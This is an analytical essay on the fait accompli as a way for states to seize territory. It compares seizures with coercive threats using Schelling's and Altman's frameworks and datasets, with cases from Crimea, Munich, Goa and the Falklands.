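# Seizing Gains by Fait Accompli Instead of Coercive Threats

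## Three ways to take something from an adversary

In international politics, a fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one state takes unilaterally at an adversary's expense, expecting the adversary to accept the loss rather than escalate. States have long made such gains, but scholars of war and crisis mostly mentioned them in passing because they were building theories about how states make threats, why adversaries believe them, and when they fail. Jackson (2016), who had encountered the problem as a Pentagon strategist, reviewed the classic works in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* and found casual references in many of them but sustained analysis in almost none. Recent writers commonly cite Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 as an example.

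At the end of February 2014, soldiers in green uniforms without insignia occupied government buildings and airfields in Crimea, then surrounded the Ukrainian bases there. Russia at first denied that the soldiers were Russian, but within three weeks it had annexed the territory. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, puts Ukraine's loss at 10,000 square miles of land, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

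Russia could instead have massed an army at the border, threatened to attack unless the government in Kyiv handed over Crimea, and waited for an answer. Kyiv would then have had time to reinforce its garrisons and ask NATO countries for help, and a Ukrainian leader would have had to take public responsibility for any surrender. Russia sent no such ultimatum before it seized Crimea, so Kyiv learned what Moscow wanted only when it lost the peninsula.

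### Brute force and coercion

The usual vocabulary for this choice comes from *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the opening essay of Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, distinguished between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you".

Taking, in Schelling's scheme, is brute force, in which a state gets or imposes an outcome by defeating or disabling its adversary. Success depends on the state's strength and not on the enemy's wishes, and Schelling observed that forcible action works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Making someone give is coercion, in which a state gets an adversary to act as it wishes by threatening harm. Success then depends almost entirely on the enemy's wishes. A threat works only if the adversary has something to lose, understands which behaviour will bring on the harm, and believes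 that complying will avert it, since someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply.

Brute force succeeds when it is used, but a threat succeeds best when its maker never has to carry it out. Schelling uses prison as an example. Authorities who use jail to keep criminals off the streets can measure success by how many they lock up, whereas those who use it to deter crime measure success by how few they have to lock up.

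Coercion includes deterrence, which uses threats to keep an adversary from changing the status quo, and compellence, which uses threats to make an adversary change it, for example by ceding land. Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, and explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others, because anyone who wants to get through must decide to hit him. A driver who wants the parked car gone has a harder job, because he must drive at it too fast to stop, leaving only the other driver able to prevent the crash. A deterrent threat can also stand indefinitely, whereas a compellent threat needs a deadline, and an order to "go back" leaves unclear how far.

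Whether a threat works depends on what the adversary believes about the threatener's capability and resolve. Capability is what a state can do, and resolve is its willingness to accept the losses and risks of fighting over a given stake. Schelling illustrated this with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, an anarchist chemist whom the London police leave alone because he carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the trigger. The chemist explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would blow himself up.

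A signal is any statement or act, such as a speech, a mobilisation or a missile test, meant to convince an adversary of one's capability or resolve. Some threats need very little signalling. Schelling wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the Americans would defend France. Washington put its signalling effort into commitments like the one to France.

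### Grabbing the wallet

Russia's seizure of Crimea fits neither category well. Russia did not coerce Ukraine in the ordinary sense, because it did not make the Ukrainian government give anything up. It also did not defeat the Ukrainian army, or try to.

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, uses a robbery to distinguish three strategies. A criminal with a gun meets a wealthy man who is holding his wallet. He can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can demand the wallet and threaten to shoot, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli. Altman's historical example of brute force is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. His example of coercion is the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland that Czechoslovakia gave up to Hitler in 1938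 under threat of war. In Crimea, brute force would have required Russia to beat Ukraine's army and dictate terms.

The gun has a different use in each version of the robbery. The first kind of robber fires it. The one who makes demands points it, and his whole plan depends on the victim believing that he would fire. The one who grabs may never draw it at all. It matters to him afterwards, when the victim is deciding whether to give chase. Altman makes the same point about states: a challenger does not need credibility to make the gain, though credibility helps it keep the gain. (The challenger is the state that seeks a gain, and the defender is the state that would lose by it.)

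In Altman's short definition of a fait accompli, the challenger makes a limited gain "without permission" and hopes the other side will give way rather than escalate.

"Without permission" means that the challenger takes the thing rather than receiving it as a concession, so nobody on the other side has to sign, withdraw or agree. Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, a dissertation on China's maritime disputes, notes that a fait accompli resembles a deterrent threat because it needs only inaction from its target. The resemblance is close, since soldiers holding a captured hill do threaten anyone who might try to climb it. Jackson is right that some faits accomplis carry a threat, even if many challengers take care to avoid making one. But the challenger now wants the defender to leave things as they are. It is in the position of Schelling's parked driver, and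 the defender, if it wants the hill back, has the harder job of making somebody move.

Schelling drew an analogy from accident law, where the party that had the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision bears responsibility for it. In strategy, when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges the status quo to its liking and leaves the other side the last chance to avoid it.

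"Limited" does not mean small. Crimea is about the size of Massachusetts. What matters is that Ukraine came out of the episode with a government, an army and most of its territory, and therefore with a great deal to lose by fighting. A state that faces extinction has much less reason to hold back, which is presumably why Altman considers the strategy viable only for limited aims. (A challenger can of course come back for another slice, a practice known as salami tactics.)

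A state attempting a fait accompli hopes to avoid a war rather than win one, but it can misjudge the defender. Altman therefore puts calculated risk at the centre of the strategy. The challenger has to estimate how much the defender minds the loss, whereas a state that sets out to disable its enemy has to estimate the enemy's strength.

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) described a crisis as a challenger looking for things it can take and a defender trying to protect them with red lines, the boundaries whose crossing it has threatened to punish. This differs from the established view, in which states make gains by signalling resolve until the other side gives way. In Altman's account, states need not be mainly trying to convince each other that they are willing to fight. His data on territorial crises since 1918 fit this account, at least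 in that seizures of territory far outnumber coerced cessions.

A fait accompli is also easy to confuse with what Altman calls imposed pressure. According to a review in South Asian Voices, a state carrying out a fait accompli seizes the disputed object, or part of it, while a state imposing pressure creates a new status quo that hurts the adversary. A blockade is imposed pressure. Like a state that seizes something, the blockading state acts unilaterally and leaves the next move to the other side. But it gets what it wants only if the other side gives way, so a blockade is a slow kind of compellence.

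### Where other writers draw the line

Most definitions share a core idea but differ in details that determine which cases count.

According to Fischerkeller (2020), in *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, Alexander George, who wrote widely on coercive diplomacy, thought of the fait accompli as a quick and decisive change to the situation that escapes unwanted retaliation. But the change doesn't seem to have to be quick. China spent years dredging sand to build artificial islands in the South China Sea, and both Hastey and Jackson count the result as a fait accompli.

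The clause about retaliation in George's definition causes more trouble. If a fait accompli avoids retaliation by definition, then no fait accompli can fail. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 would not count, because it led to a war with Britain. Altman's definition depends on what the challenger hopes for, so it includes the Falklands as a failure. Measuring how often seizures succeed requires a definition like Altman's, because George's includes only successes.

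In their standard study of crisis bargaining, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing emphasized that a fait accompli reverses the two sides' roles. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, quotes their line that "the former defender is now the potential challenger", and must carry the burden of starting any further confrontation. Oran Young, another early writer on crises, put it more neatly in a phrase that Jackson quotes: "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". These are probably the best short statements of why the strategy works, but they are too broad as definitions, because a state that conquers its neighbour outright also leaves the neighbour's allies to start any further confrontation. Maass's own definition of a fait accompli, as a deliberate alteration of the status quo without the adversary's prior consent, is similarly broad. He treats limited scope as a separate ingredient of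 salami tactics, whereas Altman includes it in the definition of a fait accompli.

Ahmer Tarar, who published a formal model of the military fait accompli in 2016, adds a requirement that the act itself be costly. This changes very little for territory, because moving troops is always costly. It would matter for gains that a state can make at almost no cost, such as by issuing a decree or copying a rival's files. Hastey also narrows the definition, limiting it to a limited unilateral *military* revision of the status quo. This suits a study of reefs and islands, and he concedes that other kinds exist. For example, a government can present a fait accompli without using military force by recognising a breakaway province as independent.

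Altman's version seems the most useful of these. It covers failures as well as successes and slow gains as well as fast ones, and it does not depend on what the challenger takes.

### Hard cases

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, overran it in about two days and annexed all of it. Altman and Colas both class this as brute force. Toward Kuwait it plainly was, since Iraq left no Kuwaiti government in the country to decide whether to relent. Toward the United States it looks different, because Iraq did nothing to disable American power and had no means of doing so. Iraq took something Washington cared about and apparently gambled that Washington would protest and then put up with it. The gamble failed when a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early in 1991.

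So the invasion was brute force against one state and a fait accompli against another, and neither label applies without specifying the adversary. Schelling made a similar point about the German air raids on London in 1940. To Londoners the bombs were pure violence, which might frighten them into panic. A few casualties were not going to coerce Churchill, but the bombs were a cause of inefficiency for him because they wrecked transport and kept people from their work.

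American defence debates often skip this step. *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy* (Kofman, 2020) described territorial conquest by fait accompli as a central problem in US defence planning. But if Russia or China tried to conquer all of a small American ally, that would be a fait accompli only for the United States. The ally would be fighting for its existence and would have few of the reasons Ukraine had to relent over Crimea.

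A fait accompli does not seem to require surprise. India had wanted Goa, a Portuguese colony on its western coast, since independence and had pressed Lisbon for years to leave, so Portugal almost certainly knew what India wanted. Lisbon refused, and in December 1961 Indian troops took the territory in about two days. Portugal still had an army and an empire, but it protested and did not fight to recover Goa. The seizure still seems to meet the definition, because India took a limited piece of Portugal's possessions without consent and left Lisbon to decide whether to go to war over it. Altman says only that the strategy "often exploits the element of surprise".

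The case also shows how to classify a failed demand. If a challenger demands land, is refused and then takes it, the gain counts as a seizure. Land counts as gained by threat only if the defender hands it over.

Under Hastey's rule, the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 began with surprise attacks rather than faits accomplis. The rule classifies a sudden seizure as a surprise attack if it comes with a declaration of war or as part of a larger battle plan. Israel opened the war of June 1967 by destroying most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and went on to occupy Sinai, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked to win some of that land back. Egypt expected a war and had planned to fight one, as Israel had in 1967, although its territorial aim was fairly modest, a foothold on the far bank of the Suez Canal, and might have been small enough for a fait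 accompli.

This distinction depends heavily on intention, which outsiders can only infer. Schelling accepted the same difficulty in his own scheme. The German offensive at Verdun in 1916 was brute force if it was meant to remove the French infantry as a military obstacle, and coercion if it was meant to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable to France. The attacker's choice of targets is a reasonable but imperfect guide to intention, since a state that expects acquiescence has little reason to bomb airfields far from the territory it wants.

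In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, whose owners were mainly British and French. Jackson points out that writers on security commonly cite this as a fait accompli, although it was neither gradual nor coercive. Hastey lists it among *territorial* faits accomplis, alongside Crimea. That is hard to accept, because the canal already lay inside Egypt. Nasser took a company and control of a waterway, but no other state lost land.

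Nasser's nationalization of the Suez Canal Company still fits Altman's general definition of a fait accompli. It was a risky one, because Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the autumn of 1956, which Nasser had probably not intended to bring about. But it was not a land grab, meaning a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of lasting control. When Altman compares seizure with threat, he counts land grabs against coerced cessions, in which a state gives up territory in response to an explicit military threat. The comparison leaves out gains like Nasser's, so it is firm evidence about land and weaker evidence about companies, technology, legal rights or anything else that one state might take from another.

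The remaining gains are those the victim never discovers. Fischerkeller wants to extend the concept of a fait accompli to computer networks, using China's theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management as his example. He drops the word "quick" from the definition because many such operations are very slow. The security company Mandiant reported in 2013 that Chinese operators stealing intellectual property stayed inside a target's network for 356 days on average. Fischerkeller observes that the United States usually learns of such exploitation only after the gain is complete.

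But for those 356 days the victim is not relenting, because it does not know that anything has been taken. For Maass, the defining feature of a fait accompli is that the adversary must face a changed reality and decide whether to accept it or try to reverse it. Fischerkeller's own definition likewise has the target choosing to relent. By either standard, an undiscovered gain is theft rather than a fait accompli. The thief is counting on the victim's ignorance, whereas Russia in Crimea was counting on Ukraine's reluctance to fight. The theft can become a fait accompli when the victim finds out, since the victim cannot undo the copying and must then decide whether retaliating is worthwhile.

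In a fait accompli, the challenger can hide how it made the gain, but the defender can still see what it has lost. Russia hid for a time whose soldiers were in Crimea, but the government in Kyiv knew that it had lost the peninsula.

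## How often states gain territory by seizure and by threat

The main evidence that states gain territory more often by seizure than by threat is a count of territorial changes. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, Altman (2017) looked for every case between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized part of another's territory or gave up territory in response to another state's public threat. He found 112 seizures and 13 surrenders.

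Altman considers territory the best single issue for comparing seizures with threats. States have wanted land throughout the period, they can gain it by either method, and a change of control is hard to hide. Concessions on trade or weapons are less clear-cut because a government may make them secretly, carry them out only partly, or reverse them the following year. Historians then argue about whether the threat contributed to them.

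### What goes into the count

Altman's definition of a land grab, with its requirement that the challenger means to stay, leaves out a good deal. A patrol that strays over a border and goes home has no intention of staying, and neither does a column that crosses to burn a guerrilla camp. Altman also sets aside attempts to conquer a whole country, which Altman treated in a 2018 briefing as the territorial form of brute force. (One chart in that briefing leaves out overseas colonies as well.)

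A cession counts as coerced only if the threat was explicit and public. This excludes cases where a weak state cedes territory to a strong neighbour out of general nervousness.

Altman searched existing datasets for cases, including a list of threats from Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). Sechser, a political scientist, had built the list because the collections scholars normally used were poor sources for studying threats. The largest, on militarised disputes, held 1,881 episodes from those years, and Sechser could match only 124 of them to a compellent threat. In a collection of 435 international crises, he could match 117. Much of the rest consisted of airspace violations, border guards shooting at each other and attacks made without any demand.

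Sechser's list includes only cases in which a state demands that another state change the material situation in some way and backs the demand with a threat of force. He leaves out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and threats with no clear demand. He also leaves out challengers that seize something first and issue demands afterwards. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on Imia, an Aegean islet that Turkey calls Kardak, and each warned the other to drop its claim. Like Hastey, Sechser sees this kind of warning as closer to deterrence than to compellence.

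An earlier dataset of threats, published in 1986, did not separate threats from faits accomplis. It listed the Soviet Union as making a compellent threat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although Moscow had threatened nobody. As Sechser points out, the Soviets hoped to finish the missile sites before Washington found them, so that Washington would have to accept them. If scholars count such cases as threats, threats will seem to be how states make gains.

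When a challenger demands land, is refused and takes it anyway, Sechser counts the threat as a failure and separately records that the challenger got the land by force.

### The totals

The accepted manuscript of Altman's article reports 105 land grabs and 12 coerced cessions through 2015, while the published version reports 112 and 13 through 2016. One extra year is unlikely to have produced seven more land grabs, so Altman presumably added or reclassified some older cases. In both versions, land grabs outnumber coerced cessions by about nine to one.

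| Version | Period | Land grabs | Coerced cessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted manuscript | 1918–2015 | 105 | 12 |
| Accepted manuscript, before 1945 | 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 |
| Accepted manuscript, since 1945 | 1945–2015 | 75 | 1 |
| Published article | 1918–2016 | 112 | 13 |

The ratio of land grabs to coerced cessions rose sharply after 1945. The manuscript reports 75 land grabs and one coerced cession since then. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 30 land grabs and 11 coerced cessions for the earlier period, a ratio of less than three to one. After 1945, states almost stopped gaining land through threats but kept seizing it at about the same pace as before, roughly one land grab a year. Because the number of states more than doubled, any given state became less likely to seize land.

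Even in the earlier period, most cessions came within a few years. Nine of the twelve cessions in the manuscript occurred between 1937 and 1940. Outside those four years, states gained territory by threat three times in almost a century.

The only case since 1945 of a state gaining territory by threat is West Irian, the western half of New Guinea, which the Netherlands had kept when the rest of the Dutch East Indies became independent as Indonesia. In December 1961 President Sukarno ordered a mobilisation to take it. Indonesia bought Soviet weapons, landed small parties of troops by boat and parachute, and made clear that an invasion would follow. The United States pressed the Dutch to settle. In August 1962 they agreed to leave, and after a few months of United Nations administration Indonesia took over in May 1963. Even this case involved some force as well as threats, because Indonesian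 soldiers were already in the territory when the Dutch signed.

### Munich

The Sudetenland crisis of 1938, the best-known territorial crisis of the twentieth century, is one of the rare cases in which a state gained territory by threat. Hitler demanded the region, home to about three million German speakers, and threatened war if he didn't get it. Czechoslovakia gave up the region even though it had a modern army, strong fortifications along that border and an alliance with France.

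On 21 September 1938, Britain and France told Czechoslovakia that it could not expect their help if it refused to give up its mainly German districts. It accepted. Hitler then also demanded that German troops move in by 1 October, and Czechoslovakia and the British fleet mobilised. On 29 September the leaders of Germany, Italy, Britain and France met in Munich and gave Hitler most of what he had asked for, while the Czechoslovak envoys waited outside. German troops crossed the border on 1 October without a battle, and Czechoslovakia lost its fortifications along with the land. Germany occupied Prague the following March.

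This is a coerced cession by any definition. To get it, Hitler had to convince three governments that he would fight, and he gave them about two weeks to prepare. He also needed Czechoslovakia's main ally to press it to give in. He may not even have wanted the threat to succeed, since in May he had signed a directive declaring his decision to destroy Czechoslovakia by force. Sechser keeps threats of doubtful sincerity in his dataset because insincerity is often obvious only in hindsight.

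Poland, Germany and the Soviet Union also gained territory by threat between 1938 and 1940. Poland sent Czechoslovakia an ultimatum for the district of Teschen as the Munich conference ended, and got it within a day. Lithuania gave up the port of Memel to Germany in March 1939. Romania surrendered Bessarabia and northern Bukovina to the Soviet Union in June 1940, two days after an ultimatum. In each case, a small state faced a much larger one or several enemies at once, and no great power was willing to help. Finland refused Soviet demands in the autumn of 1939 and had to fight the Soviet Union that winter.

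Munich is not typical of how states acquire land, though statesmen and scholars have long drawn lessons from it about what happens when governments give in to threats. Those lessons may well be sound.

### How often threats are tried

Altman counted gains but not attempts, so his totals cannot show which strategy is more likely to work. If states had tried a thousand land grabs and fifteen threats, the same totals would mean that threats had a much higher success rate.

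The count of gains also favors seizures over threats, because a land grab counts once troops take the ground, even if they later lose it. Altman's seizures of islands include the Falklands, which Argentina held for about ten weeks in 1982. The total of 112 land grabs therefore includes some gains that later fighting or withdrawals reduced or reversed.

Sechser's dataset fills part of this gap because it counts threats whether or not they worked. Such threats were not rare. The dataset lists 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, about two and a half a year. Of these, 123 involved territory, more than any other kind of demand.

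Coercive threats also succeed more often than one might infer from Altman's thirteen cases. The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4 per cent. In *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann counted a threat in the same dataset as successful only if the challenger also used no military force, which lowers the success rate to a little over 30 per cent. They still conclude that successful threats are "quite common".

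Dividing Altman's 13 cessions by Sechser's 123 territorial threats gives about one in ten, which is not a valid success rate for threats to gain land. The datasets end in different years and, more importantly, Sechser's territorial category is much wider than demands for cession. It includes disputes over stretches of sea and every demand that an army leave a disputed area. Sechser's published totals don't provide a success rate for territorial threats either. In those totals, 87 threats succeeded and, by coincidence, 87 involved no territory, so the territorial threats could all have failed or mostly succeeded.

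*Standoffs* lists about forty threats by nuclear-armed states that failed between 1945 and 2001. Nearly all the territorial demands on the list are orders to withdraw. Britain told Saudi Arabia to leave the Buraimi Oasis, on the Arabian peninsula, in 1952 and Argentina to leave the Falklands in 1982. The Soviet Union told China to leave Zhenbao, a river island on their border, in 1969. The United States and Britain told Iraq to leave Kuwait in 1990. None of the states making the listed threats demanded that a government sign over a province.

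In several of these cases the challenger was trying to undo a seizure that someone else had just made, so some of Sechser's territorial threats were responses to a fait accompli. This also suggests that nuclear powers have rarely tried to gain land by explicit threat. By Sechser's count, they fully succeeded with six threats against non-nuclear states, but none of the six won them land. They included the Soviet demand in 1956 that France stop its operations at Suez and the American threat that removed the Trujillo regime from the Dominican Republic in 1961.

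There are two possible explanations for why states made 75 land grabs but obtained only one cession by coercion. Threats for land may usually fail, or states may seldom make them, perhaps because they expect failure. The second explanation seems at least partly right for the nuclear powers. Which explanation is right matters less for predicting what a challenger will do, since under either one, states that wanted land mostly chose to take it. It matters more to a challenger deciding whether a threat would work, because if states rarely made threats, the single cession doesn't show that threats usually fail.

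Some other patterns in the dataset are odd enough to bear on that decision:

| Threats from challengers that... | Full compliance | Threats from other challengers |
|---|---|---|
| outspent the target militarily | 36% | 60% |
| had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 18% | 46% |
| mobilised or made a show of force | 50% | 12.5% |

In these figures from Sechser, strong challengers did worse than weak ones, while those that displayed their forces did much better than those that didn't. These are raw comparisons, and states choose when to make threats. A strong state may ask for more, or may make a threat only when its strength hasn't already got it what it wanted quietly. When Sechser and Fuhrmann tested the nuclear result with several statistical models that allowed for such differences, the disadvantage for nuclear states was no longer statistically significant, but no advantage appeared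 either. They interpret this to mean that nuclear weapons do not help with compellence, rather than that they hurt.

Sechser also finds that his success rate is lower than the 59 per cent and 50 per cent reported in two studies of deterrent threats made on behalf of other states. The difference fits Schelling's claim that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser calls this conclusion tentative because states use the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

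### Could the gap be an artefact?

Several features of the count might inflate the number of seizures or shrink the number of successful threats.

Retaliation can raise the count of land grabs. If one state grabs an island and its rival grabs it back, or takes the island next door, a single quarrel adds two seizures. Altman reports 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which 28 were "unique", presumably because some islands changed hands more than once. If the same proportion held for all land grabs, the 112 would shrink to about 87. But it isn't obvious that counter-seizures should be deducted. A state that wants a lost island back could issue an ultimatum, so if it sends marines instead, it has chosen the same strategy as its rival. Altman's briefing treats counter-seizure this way, and suggests that Japan might answer a Chinese landing on the largest of the Senkaku Islands by occupying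 the smaller ones.

Altman's total may also miss some cases because it covers publicly declared threats, and governments can make threats in private. Robert Kennedy, for example, delivered the bluntest American threat of the Cuban missile crisis in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador. Private threats surely lie behind some transfers of land that looked voluntary, but it is hard to believe that there are a hundred of them. Since a transfer of land can't be kept secret, each hidden case would have to be a known change of border for which historians have accepted the wrong explanation. Sechser did not require threats to be public, and he still found contemporary press or other public coverage for more than 90 per cent of his cases. That is only mildly reassuring, since a researcher is most likely to find the threats that somebody reported.

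Negotiated settlements are harder to classify. A threat may fail at the time but still bring the defender into negotiations, where it gives up something years later. In 1969, after the fighting over Zhenbao, the Soviet Union threatened China to make it negotiate about the border. China came to talks that autumn, and the two countries settled most of the border in 1991, with Zhenbao going to China. Neither dataset is designed to show who coerced whom in such a case, or into what. Both rely on a demand and a response close enough together to connect, so they will miss slow coercion and the influence of a powerful army that nobody mentions during the talks. The defence of Altman's rule is that if unspoken pressure counted as a threat, almost any concession by a weaker state to a stronger one would count as successful coercion. Claims about coercion would then be of little use, because no case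 could contradict them.

Altman excludes the taking of whole countries because he is comparing ways of making limited gains, and this leaves out some of the most dramatic successes of threats. In March 1938 the Austrian chancellor resigned under a German ultimatum, and German troops marched in the next day. A year later Hitler threatened to bomb Prague and bullied the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, into signing away what remained of his country. In June 1940 Moscow sent ultimatums to Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, and by August it had annexed all three. Counting all five cases as successful threats would raise the published total from 13 to 18. Seizures, at the reduced figure of 87, would still outnumber them by nearly five to one, even with every doubtful choice so far made in favour of threats. All five cases also fall between 1937 and 1940, the years that already supply most of the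 cessions.

A more serious objection than any of these is that the totals count an uninhabited reef the same as the Sudetenland. Bessarabia and northern Bukovina, which were gained by threat, together covered about 20,000 square miles, twice the area of Crimea, and held more than three million people. Most seizures have been far smaller. A count weighted by land or population would favour threats much more, at least up to 1940. The evidence is strong that states make gains more often by seizure than by threat, but much weaker that they have gained more in total by seizure. The objection matters much less after 1945, because West Irian is the only gain by threat in that period.

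### The record after 1945

Scholars used to think that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and almost ceased after 1975. They usually attributed the decline to a norm of territorial integrity, a shared understanding that states should not take each other's land. If conquest had nearly ceased, a finding about how states take land would be mainly of historical interest.

Using fuller data than earlier studies, Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer entire states had declined, but that attempts to take parts of states had continued and were far more common than those studies had recognised. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, whereas more recent challengers tend to seize a small area first and then try to avoid a war. Altman concludes that states are restrained mostly by a reluctance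 to start wars, and much less by any objection to moving borders. Seizures of small, thinly populated places, which are the least likely to cause a war, have not declined.

Altman has since extended the data in a book, *Taking Territory*. According to *Dan Altman* (Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, 2026), the book draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, and the fait accompli has become "the predominant mode of conquest". Attempts at conquest are a broader category than successful seizures of parts of states, so the 175 do not update the earlier count of 112. They also come with no comparable count of coerced cessions, so the nine-to-one ratio still rests on the 2017 article and stops at 2016.

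Later cases have been harder to classify than Crimea. In the spring of 2020, Chinese troops moved into several disputed areas of Ladakh, on the border with India, without first demanding that India leave. That looks like a land grab, if China meant to stay. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was brute force, since Russian columns drove on Kyiv to bring down the government, and it led to the kind of war that a fait accompli is supposed to avoid.

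States also still use threats to try to gain land. In December 2023 Venezuela held a referendum on its claim to Essequibo, roughly two-thirds of neighbouring Guyana, and moved troops towards the border, but Guyana gave up nothing. The closest recent case to a coerced cession may be Armenia's return of four deserted border villages to Azerbaijan in May 2024, which it had held since the early 1990s. Azerbaijan had demanded the villages, and the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had told people living nearby that a refusal could mean war. But Azerbaijan implied its threat more than it declared it, and both governments described the handover as a step in marking their common border.

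## What happens after a seizure

Altman's count includes land the challenger later lost, but his accepted manuscript also records how many of the gains from 1918 to 2015 lasted.

| | Land grabs | Coerced cessions |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 105 | 12 |
| Still held when the dispute ended | 52 | 12 |
| Held without interruption for ten years | 42 | 4 |

In about half of the land grabs, the challenger had lost what it took by the end of the dispute. "Dispute" here evidently means the immediate confrontation, not the underlying quarrel over who owns the land, because the Sudetenland counts as held even though Czechoslovakia got it back in 1945.

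The table includes failed land grabs but not failed threats, so the perfect score for cessions overstates how well threats work. Among gains that lasted, seizures still outnumber cessions by 52 to 12 at the end of the dispute and by 42 to 4 after ten years.

Altman left cases after 2005 out of the ten-year figures because a state that seized land in 2008, for example, could not have held it for ten years by 2015. This is why Crimea is missing. At roughly one land grab a year, the omission probably removes about ten cases, so the share of seizures that lasted is a little higher than 42 out of 105.

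The Second World War distorts the figure for cessions much more than the figure for land grabs. Nine of the twelve cessions date from 1937 to 1940, and the war soon moved most of the borders concerned. Germany lost the Sudetenland when it lost the war. Romania retook Bessarabia in 1941 as Germany's ally and lost it again in 1944, so the Soviet Union fails the ten-year test for a province that it then kept until 1991. At least five of the eight cessions that failed the test come from those four years. The war undid some land grabs too, but they make up a much smaller part of the 105. The figures therefore don't show that ceded land is harder to keep than seized land. Indonesia, which gained West Irian in peacetime, had no trouble holding it for ten years.

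### War and counter-seizure

The 105 land grabs consist of 77 initial seizures and 28 immediate retaliatory seizures by the defender. More than a third of the initial seizures (28 of 77) led to wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, a high rate for a strategy that is supposed to avoid war. Some may have led to both war and a retaliatory seizure, so between 21 and 49 of the 77 led to neither.

Retaliation also makes it hard to tell how often a first move succeeds. The published totals include 52 gains still held at the end, but they do not show how many of those came from the 77 initial seizures and how many from the 28 counter-seizures. If all 28 counter-seizures held, only 24 initial seizures did, or fewer than a third. If no counter-seizures held, 52 initial seizures did, or about two-thirds.

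The risk of war depends heavily on what the challenger takes. By Altman's count, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands is the only island seizure since 1918 that has led to war. He adds that in a century no third country has fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure. Ngo Di Lan, writing in The National Interest's *South China Sea*, explains that outsiders tend to stay out because a quick seizure doesn't give them the time to step in that a demand or a long invasion would. Once it is over, they can help only by driving the challenger off, which usually means using force themselves.

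Even small seizures can lead to fighting between nuclear-armed states. Altman observes that such states have fought each other directly twice, over Zhenbao in 1969 and at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999. At Kargil, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. Pakistan apparently expected India to accept the loss. India found the intruders in May and spent two months fighting to retake the positions, and Pakistan withdrew its remaining troops in July.

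According to the Dickey Center, Altman's *Taking Territory* traces many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculated faits accomplis. Britain was the power most likely to object in two of the best-known gambles, and it reacted very differently to each.

### Abu Musa and the Falklands

Abu Musa is a small island in the Persian Gulf, near the shipping route through the Strait of Hormuz. In 1971 it belonged to Sharjah, an Arab sheikhdom under British protection, but Iran also claimed it. Britain had announced that it would withdraw from the Gulf by the end of that year. On 30 November, days before British protection ended, Iranian troops landed on the island. The same day they took the islands of Greater and Lesser Tunb from the neighbouring sheikhdom of Ras al-Khaimah, and a few people died in the fighting there.

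Britain did not intervene. Iraq broke off relations with Iran, and the newly formed United Arab Emirates, which Sharjah had joined, took its complaint to the United Nations. Half a century later, Iran still held all three islands.

Abu Musa does not quite fit the definition of a fait accompli, because Sharjah's ruler, under heavy pressure, had just accepted an arrangement that let Iran station troops on part of the island while both sides kept their claims. The Tunbs fit better, since the ruler of Ras al-Khaimah had refused any deal. In both places Iran correctly judged that the sheikhdoms could not fight it alone and that Britain would not start a war over islands it was about to stop protecting.

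Argentina had some reason to expect similar indifference over the Falklands. In 1976 it had quietly occupied Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island in the far South Atlantic. The British government let the occupation stand and, according to The National Interest, kept it from Parliament and the public for eighteen months.

*既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* (Onishi, 2023), a Japanese defence institute study of threats as a response to faits accomplis, describes the reasoning behind Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands. Argentina's military junta thought Britain had more important concerns than some distant islands, and it saw that Margaret Thatcher's government was cutting the navy to save money. The junta expected the United States to stay neutral because Washington needed Argentina for its Latin America policy. It also doubted that Britain could fight a campaign thousands of miles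 from home.

Argentina originally planned only to remove the small British garrison and the officials, then withdraw its troops. An international administration would run the islands while the two governments negotiated a settlement that recognised Argentine sovereignty and protected the islanders' interests. Argentina did not prepare to defend the islands against a British attempt to retake them.

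The landing in the Falklands on 2 April went easily, but the celebrations in Argentina ruined the plan. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the unpopular government, was carried away by the applause and declared that Argentina would never leave. After that, any compromise might have brought his government down. Thatcher's government probably would not have survived publicly giving up the islands either.

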